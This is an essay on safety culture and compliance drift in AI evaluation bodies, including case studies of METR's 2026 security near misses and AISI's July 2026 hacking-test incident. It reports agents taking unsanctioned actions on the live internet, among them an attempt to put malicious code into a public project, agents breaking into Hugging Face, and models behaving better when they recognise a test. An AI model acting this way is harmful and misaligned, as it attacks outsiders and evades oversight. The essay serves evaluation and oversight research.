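# Organisational culture and compliance drift in AI safety evaluation bodies

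## Who evaluates frontier AI, and how an evaluator can fail

An AI safety evaluation body tests AI models, or checks how the companies that build them handle safety, and reports what it finds. Some are government bodies, and others are non-profits or commercial firms. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. They look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for behaviour the developer never intended.

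Like any organisation that handles risk, an evaluation body has a safety culture, meaning the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it competes with a deadline, a client or a budget. It can also undergo compliance drift, in which staff keep reporting that they follow the safety rules while their work gradually moves away from what the rules were for. Direct evidence of how this happens inside AI evaluators is recent and limited because these bodies are only a few years old. Most of what researchers know about it comes from older fields, such as financial auditing and the regulation of dangerous industries.

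### What an evaluator does

An evaluation is a test in which researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, some look for bad behaviour, and some examine a company's safety procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on access to non-public information.

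Compliance means doing what a rule, contract or standard requires. It does not guarantee safety, because a company can comply with a bad rule, and an evaluator can follow its own procedures exactly and learn very little. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The developer of an unreleased model chooses who may test it and for how long. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems are capable of, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model. It narrowed its assessment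 to fit and then received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The next step is designing the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a first joint guide to good practice, which government institutes from ten jurisdictions finished that year. Evaluators should define what they want to find out, pick benchmarks that measure it, keep the model's settings and the scoring criteria comparable across evaluations, and keep logs. They should also work on capability elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, for instance with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Evaluators who put too little effort into elicitation can easily underrate a model, because the people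 who misuse it later will make that effort. The French institute, INESIA, also advises evaluators short of time or money to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change it.

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, which often mentions evaluation results but can leave out most of the methods behind them. Some evaluators publish their own reports in full. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research non-profit Transluce, told NPR, "Transparency is quite poor overall right now."

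The developer decides how to respond to an evaluation. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the company decides whether to release the model. The company may train the model to refuse certain requests, disclose the bad behaviour, or postpone the launch. An outside evaluator in this arrangement can warn, and can publish if its contract allows, but it cannot block a release.

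### The organisations that do the testing

The best-known government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to an international network, founded in 2024, whose other members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. A publicly funded institute does not need developers' fees, but it still needs their models, which governments have mostly requested rather than demanded. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for the US government to examine frontier models before release, which was also voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

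Outside government, research organisations, most of them non-profits, do much of the prominent work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception. Transluce studies model behaviour, and Stosz also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Commercial firms do less of the publicly known work. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability, and in September 2026 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees.

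Developers' own teams test every major model before any outsider does and have the best view of it, but they answer to the company that wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "grading their own homework" and point to the approach's poor record in other industries. Outside evaluators are more independent but see less. The same paper notes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. These seldom show whether a negative finding was softened before publication.

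Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Budget figures are harder to find, but one investigation gives an idea of the costs. METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on it in the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the credits for free. METR has disclosed that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. A non-profit that had to buy the same computing at list price would need a major donor for each such investigation.

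### False assurance, and tests that do harm

An evaluator can fail its readers by giving them false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evaluation's evidence does not support. Even an accurate report can do this. For example, it may correctly state that testers found no dangerous ability but let readers assume that the testers searched thoroughly when they did not.

Several ordinary features of the work make failure more likely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make test results meaningful outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Brundage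 and colleagues point out that developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Stosz still counts evaluation among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen thinks it has already produced fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they cheat on a task, are not doing so for the sake of some long-term goal. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to keep readers from taking a result for more than it is. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They place the peak of current practice at level one and judge levels three and four not yet feasible. Today's evaluation reports therefore cannot prove that a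 developer has hidden nothing.

An evaluator can also harm people who have no connection to it. To test whether a model can hack, evaluators have to give it real tools and a target. If the barrier between the test and the internet fails, or if the target turns out to be real, the model can attack outsiders' systems. During 2026, AI agents (models that act through software on their own) carried out a series of attacks on business and government websites while their developers or others were testing them for hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR spent its $400,000 of credits on this case, using a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web. OpenAI ran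 the July test itself, but an outside evaluator that runs hacking tests takes on the same risk.

An evaluator can run a test without harming anyone and still give false assurance about the model. Suppose an evaluation body has one week to judge whether a new model can break into company networks. It builds a practice network on machines with no outside connection and watches every command, and nothing escapes. But to finish the list of tasks in a week, it allows the model only ten minutes for each. The model would have needed two hours per task, so it fails nearly all of them. The body reports "no evidence of dangerous capability", and the developer releases the model.

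A year later, the same body has six weeks to test the next model. It gives the model plenty of time and an internet connection for downloading tools, and it correctly reports that the model can break into networks. During testing, the model also breaks into the server of a real firm whose name resembles that of a practice target. This time the report is sound, but the evaluation has harmed an outside firm. If the firm's server had blocked the model, the body would have had a near miss and would have had to decide whether to treat it as a warning.

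The body in this story complied with its contract both times. The open connection that made its second test realistic also weakened containment, because it was the way out. Real evaluators face this trade-off between realism and containment whenever they test for hacking, and a good record on one is poor evidence about the other.

### Who now relies on evaluators

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and directs a state agency to publish the approval criteria by 1 January 2028 (text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January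 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", and they must avoid interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence (official digest in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Each audit report must describe the audit's limitations, which is a modest safeguard against false assurance.

SB 813 expressly leaves developers free to build and sell AI in California without any audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong. A "covered AI audit" means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A stand-alone test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may not count. A separate law, SB 1119, does require independent audits in one area, child safety at companies that run companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California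 Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes.

SB 813 offers developers some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the existence of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts went much further. The first gave developers of certified models an affirmative defence, which could have defeated a claim outright, and a later one gave them a presumption of reasonable care that the injured person would have had to rebut. Legislators dropped both. Even the surviving clause makes false assurance more harmful, because a weak audit may now carry some weight against the person the system harmed.

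After the signing, an executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the approval criteria forward to 1 May 2027. It also brought the register forward, though Mondaq gives the new date as 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in another. In November the state published recommendations for stronger rules. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory independent testing through training, development and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also license auditors and could revoke their licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. All of these measures need legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly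 when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal government has taken a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent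 committee of its board review compliance by the January date. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law, but in September one of its supporters was still asking for a committee vote.

Other governments also rely on evaluators, mostly by encouraging their use. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reported, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after the year's incidents.

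If the six companies keep to their schedules, they will have external auditors in place at least four months before California must publish its criteria for who is fit to do this work.

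## Safety culture in an evaluation body and how it forms

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which happened during a safety test. The test started many hours late because nearby factories needed the plant's electricity to meet their quarterly quotas. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, the late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created.

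Later that year, INSAG, a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its report on the accident. People in the nuclear industry began to use it before anyone had settled what it meant or how to assess it. INSAG took up both questions in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority for safety issues to "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Managers supply part of it by setting policies, assigning responsibilities and providing enough staff and money, and the rest depends on how people respond. INSAG warned that good practices are not enough if staff apply them mechanically. It expected every organisation that read this description to protest, "But this is what we do already", so it added questions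 to help test that claim, such as "Are procedures strictly followed even when quicker methods are available?"

### Practices, stated values and assumptions

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein distinguished three levels of culture. Artefacts are what a visitor can observe, such as tools, meetings and the way people work. Espoused values are what the organisation says it believes, such as in its policies and mission statement. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take for granted and may never have put into words. According to nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, Schein advised investigators to look for conflicts between what people do and what the organisation says, and then to find out what drives the behaviour.

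Suppose an AI evaluator's handbook says that anyone may stop a test that looks unsafe, and the testing software has a button for doing so. Nobody has pressed it in two years, although several tests behaved strangely. Perhaps none of them was dangerous. But if junior staff say they would never press the button without asking the director, they share an assumption that contradicts the handbook, and they will probably act on that assumption in a real emergency.

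A written policy is weak evidence of safety culture. IAEA (2002) called formal management systems essential but considered winning the workforce's commitment equally important. Safety climate, as distinct from culture, is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in a survey. It can change within weeks of an accident or a new director's arrival, while the culture's underlying assumptions stay the same.

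### How an overseer's culture differs

INSAG wrote mainly for the operators of power plants. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which belongs to the OECD, later asked what a good safety culture would look like inside the bodies that oversee them. A group of senior regulators answered in NEA's *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2016), which sets out five principles:

- Leaders at every level show that safety comes first.
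- Every member of staff is personally accountable for behaviour that sets the standard for safety.
- The culture promotes safety, and makes it easy to cooperate and speak openly.
- Staff work systematically and consider the whole system, including people and organisations as well as machines.
- The body keeps learning and regularly assesses itself.

A power plant could adopt nearly all of this unchanged. The differences are in how a regulator relates to the companies it oversees. NEA argues that a regulator's own habits deeply influence those companies' safety culture. For instance, if inspectors ask only for paperwork, a company may focus on producing it. NEA also insists that the operator keeps the main responsibility for safety. A regulator that starts making the operator's decisions can weaken the operator's sense that safety is its own job.

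An overseer also faces pressures that an operator does not. Companies may try to influence its judgements, and may withhold information they think it would publish. Bodies built from scratch also lack institutional memory, and NEA warns that they must create a shared view of safety among staff from very different backgrounds.

When an overseer's culture is weak, its staff may share the industry's assumptions or fail to act on their doubts. OECD (2020) gives examples of both. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulators did not challenge the widespread belief that the country's plants were safe. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, senior managers at the aviation regulator acted against the safety recommendations of their own technical experts.

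These lessons need adjusting for AI. A nuclear regulator has legal powers, whereas most AI evaluators need a developer's permission to test anything, so they probably have less influence on the developer's culture and are more exposed to pressure from the developer. NEA's principles are also based on the professional judgement of experienced regulators. The group did not test whether bodies that follow them prevent more accidents, and it acknowledged that methods for assessing a regulator's culture needed more work.

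Nuclear regulators don't run reactors, but an AI evaluator that runs a hacking test is operating something hazardous itself and bears the main responsibility for that test. It therefore needs an operator's caution in running the test as well as an inspector's independence in judging the developer. INSAG's short passage on research organisations is relevant to how the evaluator reports its results. There, INSAG asks researchers to watch for "any potential misinterpretation or misuse of their work". For an AI evaluator, that would include a developer quoting a narrow result as proof that its model is safe.

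### Founders, hiring and rewards

Schein held that a new organisation's first beliefs about how to do the work come from its founders, and that if the organisation succeeds, its members come to treat those beliefs as obviously correct and teach them to newcomers. An evaluation body whose founders won a reputation by publishing a striking result in three weeks may keep assuming that good work is done quickly, even after its tests have become dangerous.

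Hiring can reinforce the founders' assumptions or challenge them. INSAG recommended that nuclear operators consider candidates' attitudes to safety when they appoint and promote people, and NEA advises regulators to choose leaders who have shown they can foster a healthy culture. An AI evaluator that hires only machine-learning researchers will get people who know how to make a model perform, but it may have nobody who has shut down a hazardous operation because something looked slightly wrong.

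Staff learn what matters from what their leaders notice. NEA lists priorities, personal example and rewards among the ways leaders shape a culture. When leaders send conflicting messages, staff have to decide which to follow. If a director praises caution in a speech but asks only about the delivery date in weekly meetings, most people will put the delivery date first.

INSAG told nuclear plant managers not to base incentives on output alone. An evaluation body would make the equivalent mistake if it promoted people for finished reports and discoveries but gave no credit to a colleague who delayed a test for two days to check the network. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with strong safety records tend to value maintenance and avoid rewarding novelty disproportionately. This is hard for a research body because researchers build careers on new results.

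### How leaders treat errors

People learn most about a culture when something goes wrong. INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from and to encourage staff to report their own errors. It accepted discipline for gross negligence or repeated failures, as long as the punishment would not lead people to hide mistakes.

Chernobyl stimulated the psychologist James Reason's interest in the human and organisational causes of major accidents, according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*. He used the term "reporting culture" for one in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. They will do so only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly, so a reporting culture depends on what Reason called a "just culture". Staff in a just culture can admit an honest mistake without fear of punishment, but the organisation does not excuse recklessness,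 and staff know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

It is especially important that staff at an AI evaluator can report mistakes without fear, because speed matters. A researcher who has accidentally exposed a password can limit the damage by telling a colleague within minutes, but may spend the afternoon trying to fix it alone if they fear dismissal.

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, found evidence of how leadership affects reporting when she studied drug errors in eight hospital units. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises her 1996 paper, she expected units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. Instead, investigators detected more errors in units where nurses rated their manager and unit more highly.

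The result became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients did not explain it. Her explanation was that the number of detected errors depends both on how many mistakes people make and on how willing they are to report them. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey results nor the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed nurses. He found clear differences in how openly they discussed mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units who had made an error: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

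Eight units is a small sample, and the study cannot show how many errors went undetected. It still gives good reason not to rank AI evaluators by the number of incidents they admit, because the body that reports the most may be the most honest. Edmondson also told Harvard Magazine that the effect belonged to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not to the culture of a whole organisation, so two teams in the same AI institute could differ as much as two wards in the same hospital.

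Reporting an error is useful only if someone then deals with the cause. Edmondson later collaborated on a study of nurses at nine hospitals with good reputations for nursing. The nurses responded to 93% of the failures they encountered with a quick fix that let them carry on working. They were capable and dedicated but had little spare time, and their profession admired people who coped without bothering others. Many small research teams probably work much the same way.

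### What researchers bring to hazardous tests

Researchers and safety inspectors often want different things from the same test. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted the motives for evaluating AI into comparing systems, understanding them and providing assurance about them. Someone who wants to understand a model will be pleased when it does something unexpected and want to see what it does next. But if the model has hacking tools and an internet connection, the unexpected behaviour may be a reason to stop the test.

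Most research values speed, and short testing windows add to the pressure to work quickly. In dangerous industries, speed often comes at the expense of safety. Kroll and colleagues describe how the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost it in an accident. An evaluator with five days to test a model is likely to face a similar choice on a smaller scale, since a day spent checking the network leaves only four for the test.

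Researchers also like openness and informal tools. They share data so that others can find their mistakes, and they write quick programs for their own use and run them on whatever machine is available. These habits are sensible when the worst outcome is a failed experiment. But each public website gives attackers another possible way in, and an unreviewed program may contain a password to something valuable.

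Research habits can help safety too. Good researchers doubt their results, invite criticism and publish corrections, which is close to the "questioning attitude" that INSAG wanted from plant workers. An evaluation body can therefore keep its research culture rather than adopt a nuclear one, but it needs to notice when a habit that was harmless in the laboratory has become dangerous.

### METR's two near misses

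The non-profit evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026 that it considers near misses. The danger in both came from outside attackers, not from a model under test. In its account, published on 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher managed them through a "vibe-coded" web application, one written largely by an AI model, behind a Google sign-in. A flaw in the application silently switched off the sign-in and left the server open to anyone on the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, a credential that gives access to a developer's models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to use up about $600,000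 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

METR gave three reasons for failing to notice sooner. First, its large experiments often produced spurious error messages, so staff had become "very acclimated to getting lots of weird rate limit and API errors". This resembles what safety researchers call normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning sign because nothing bad has followed. Second, METR's internal dashboard did not show all users the data on requests that had hit a usage limit. Third, because METR wasn't paying for the credits, spending had no natural limit and METR had no way to set one for that key.

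The second incident began in early May, when someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. While it investigated, METR took nearly all its public services offline, including a website where outsiders could read records of its evaluations. The site contained a bug that could have let a skilled attacker read unpublished data, including some sensitive material that METR had accidentally put in the database. After a few days, METR put the vulnerable part of the site back online without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug, and METR took that part of the site down again and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had probed it in passing before the first shutdown, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

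Several things are evidence of a strong safety culture at METR. It chose to publish incidents that most outsiders would never have heard about, and it included the embarrassing detail that it had restored the faulty site. It called the incidents near misses even though it believed no sensitive information had been accessed. Its explanation of the March theft focuses on habits, dashboards and missing limits rather than presenting the researcher as the sole culprit. METR immediately revoked all the researcher's access, but that is a normal way to contain a breach and is little evidence of blame.

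METR's corrections were also specific. It clarified its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines, introduced a security review for applications researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could. It also separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead, and planned to hire a full-time security engineer.

The way METR worked before it made these changes is the evidence against a strong culture. The theft went on for three weeks. METR learned of the May campaign from a tip-off and of the bug from an outsider. It had switched the site off because of an attack and then switched it back on without finding the bug, which suggests that somebody thought the job was done once the service was restored. Sensitive data had also ended up in a database that wasn't supposed to contain any. METR had a security certification and a careful scheme for classifying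 data, but neither prevented the mistakes.

Schein's levels help explain the March theft. METR's stated policy was to guard sensitive information tightly and keep "friction" low for researchers who handled less sensitive material. The researcher had no access to sensitive material. Staff may have assumed, without saying so, that the low-risk side of the organisation needed little monitoring, but a key for public models was worth $600,000 to a thief. This is a guess that only METR's staff could confirm.

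METR's security consultants, Calif, validated its findings about the March incident, but the published account is METR's own, and METR made minor wording changes after showing the text to several AI companies. On balance, the episode suggests that METR was better at admitting weaknesses than at noticing them. Edmondson's hospital study is a reason to give METR credit for the admission, and not to assume that evaluators that report no incidents have had fewer of them.

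### Does "culture" explain anything?

Critics say that culture explains accidents only in hindsight. After a disaster, investigators find shortcuts and ignored warnings and conclude that the organisation had a weak safety culture. Another organisation may have taken the same shortcuts without an accident, but nobody investigates it. The explanation is circular if the accident is the main evidence for the weak culture.

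The sociologist Susan Silbey makes a more political criticism in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She argues that people who offer culture as both the cause of accidents and the remedy hide conflicts of interest and differences in power. They often reduce culture to individual attitudes, usually those of the workers with the least authority. She sees this as a step backwards, because regulation and insurance had shifted much of the responsibility for industrial accidents from individuals to society as a whole in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and talk of safety culture shifts it back. Such talk spread quickly. In *Talking about safety and culture*, Silbey counts more than 2,250 articles that mentioned the term between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the previous decade.

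The METR case shows why the criticism matters. At the time of the March theft, METR had no spending limit on the key, showed staff incomplete data and had not yet hired a security lead. Money, tools and staffing explain much of what happened without reference to culture. Blaming a careless researcher and prescribing better attitudes would overlook these causes.

Kroll and colleagues share many of Silbey's doubts. They warn managers against treating culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't carry them out. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the decision will hold only if the airline has already accepted that safety will sometimes cost it money. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold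 but had no power to stop the launch.

Edmondson's study offers the best answer to the charge of circularity. She measured leadership and relationships through a survey, while other investigators counted the errors separately. Her prediction was wrong, which could not have happened if "good culture" had simply meant "few errors". Researchers can therefore study at least some parts of culture without waiting for an accident and reasoning backwards from it. Edmondson thought she had found a feature of small groups, however, which limits how far this answer applies to whole organisations.

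Researchers can answer Silbey's objection by including power and resources in any description of a culture. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) similarly warn that researchers lose precision when they study "safety culture" apart from the rest of an organisation's culture. For an AI evaluator, this means asking who can stop a test, who pays for the delay and what happened to the last person who caused one. Silbey herself wants researchers to keep the concept of culture and study the conflicts within it, and she thinks competing centres of power can make technology safer.

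Large software companies already have a practice of this kind, called site reliability engineering. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, a company's leaders agree in advance how much disruption they will tolerate in a service. If disruption exceeds that limit, engineers can delay launching new features. Leaders can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

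Before a hacking test, an AI evaluator could likewise list the events that must stop the test, such as traffic to an address outside the practice network, and name someone who can stop it without asking the director. If the test continues after one of those events, the staff will have evidence of a weak safety culture before anyone outside has been harmed.

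## How practice drifts away from safety

A list of events that must stop a test works only while staff act on it. Organisations can stop acting on such rules without anyone deciding to, and researchers who studied disasters outside AI have described three ways this happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people come to accept warning signs. The safety scientist Jens Rasmussen explained how pressure to save money and effort pushes work towards the limit of what is safe. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explained how everyday routines come to differ from written rules.

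None of these theories comes from studying AI evaluators. They are still useful for examining an evaluator, because each points to different evidence, and a check that detects one kind of drift can miss another.

### Accepting a warning sign

Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the 1986 shuttle disaster. The term describes how people come to accept warning signs and departures from a standard as normal.

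The warning sign at NASA was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Concerns about them began in the late 1970s, according to *Astronomy*. Engineers fixed each problem they found, but new ones then appeared. One fix was a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk.

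In Vaughan's account, each round followed the same steps. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The weakness was that engineers compared each new problem with what NASA had accepted last time, so slightly worse damage looked minor even when the total change since the 1970s was large.

An AI evaluator could make the same mistake with its network logs. Suppose an agent unexpectedly contacts two outside addresses during a test. Staff investigate, find that it was downloading harmless software, and approve the next test. In that test, the agent contacts four, which is only two more than they have already accepted. After a year of such decisions, they approve a log with 40 addresses because last month's had 38, even though they would have stopped the first test if it had produced that log.

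The people involved need not be careless or dishonest. Vaughan's book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, describes how engineers and managers together came to a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". She returned to the subject in *System Effects*, after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Something unexpected happened to many parts on every mission, so O-ring damage and the loose foam that led to Columbia's loss did not stand out as the signs of danger they later seemed to be. METR's staff had grown used to spurious error messages before their credits were stolen, but their case fits this pattern less closely because NASA's engineers examined the problem each time and gave reasons for accepting it.

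NASA also followed its prescribed procedures throughout, according to Astronomy. An inspector who compared its conduct with its manual would have found little wrong.

### Pressure towards the limit

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as a space with three edges. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, and its staff have more work than they can accept beyond the second. The third edge is the limit of safe operation, and crossing it irreversibly may lead to an accident.

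People inside this space have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs and constantly try small variations. Rasmussen compared this to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But the variations add up to a steady drift in one direction, because staff discover which methods take less effort and managers reward the ones that cost less. Both pressures push work away from the first two edges and therefore towards the third. Safety campaigns counter this drift, but only while someone keeps them up.

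Hazardous organisations usually protect themselves with several layers of defence. Rasmussen pointed out that when one layer fails, the others still hold, so there is no accident and nobody notices the failure. When an organisation is under pressure to cut costs, its layers are likely to decay together. The safety of one person's shortcut then depends on the shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere.

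His main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. People in different parts of the business had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined. He interpreted the court reports on Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster in the same way.

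An evaluation body might protect outsiders with a network filter, a person who watches each test, and a review of the logs afterwards. An engineer loosens the filter because it keeps blocking downloads. A manager asks the watcher to cover two tests at once. The reviewer falls behind schedule and starts reading only one log in ten. Each change saves time, and each would be fairly safe if the other two defences were intact.

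Rasmussen based his model on accident reports and decades of industrial research, not on a controlled test. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned it into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. The simulation shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not how often real organisations drift.

### Local routines and written rules

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". According to ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift*, local conditions cause this separation when people on the scene cannot or do not follow the plan and so adapt it.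 Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, defines practical drift as unintentional.

Practical drift can happen because a rule written at headquarters suits the local job badly, even if no manager wants to save money. Nobody has to review a warning sign and accept it, as NASA did, and the new routine may never appear in any document.

Suppose an evaluation body's manual tells its network team to close all outside connections every evening, and its testing team to check them every morning. Closing the connections ruins overnight tests, so the network team starts closing them only at weekends. The testing team has already stopped checking because it never found one open. Each team still assumes that the other follows the manual. The open connections cause no trouble until someone leaves a powerful model running overnight.

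An inspector who watched these teams work and compared their practice with the manual would find the problem in a day. The same inspection at NASA would have missed the changing standard for O-ring damage.

### When practice stays the same and the hazard grows

An organisation can also become less safe while doing exactly what it did last year, if the thing it handles becomes more dangerous. Rasmussen described part of this problem when he noted that technology changes faster than management, and much faster than law. AI evaluators are very exposed to it because they may use the same testing environment for years, while a new and more capable model arrives every few months.

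Staff in this situation have not broken any rules, taken shortcuts or ignored warnings. Their practice still counts as compliance drift because it no longer controls the hazard that the rule was meant to control.

| Kind of drift | What changes | What drives the change | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | The standard for an acceptable warning sign | Repeated success after accepting the sign | Successive decisions, compared with the original standard |
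| Migration towards the limit (Rasmussen) | The safety margin in everyday work | Pressure to save money and effort | Trends in staff, time and checks per test |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Local routines | Written rules that suit the local work badly | The work itself, compared with the manual |
| Growing hazard | The model under test | Technical progress | The date and assumptions of the last risk decision |

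### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case against which to test these ideas. AISI ran an exercise in which AI agents tried to solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks, testing seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

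Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker. Anthropic confirms that such access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time.

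On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But AISI had designed this monitoring for general security, not to watch the test as it ran, and some of the agents' activity dated from 25 July.

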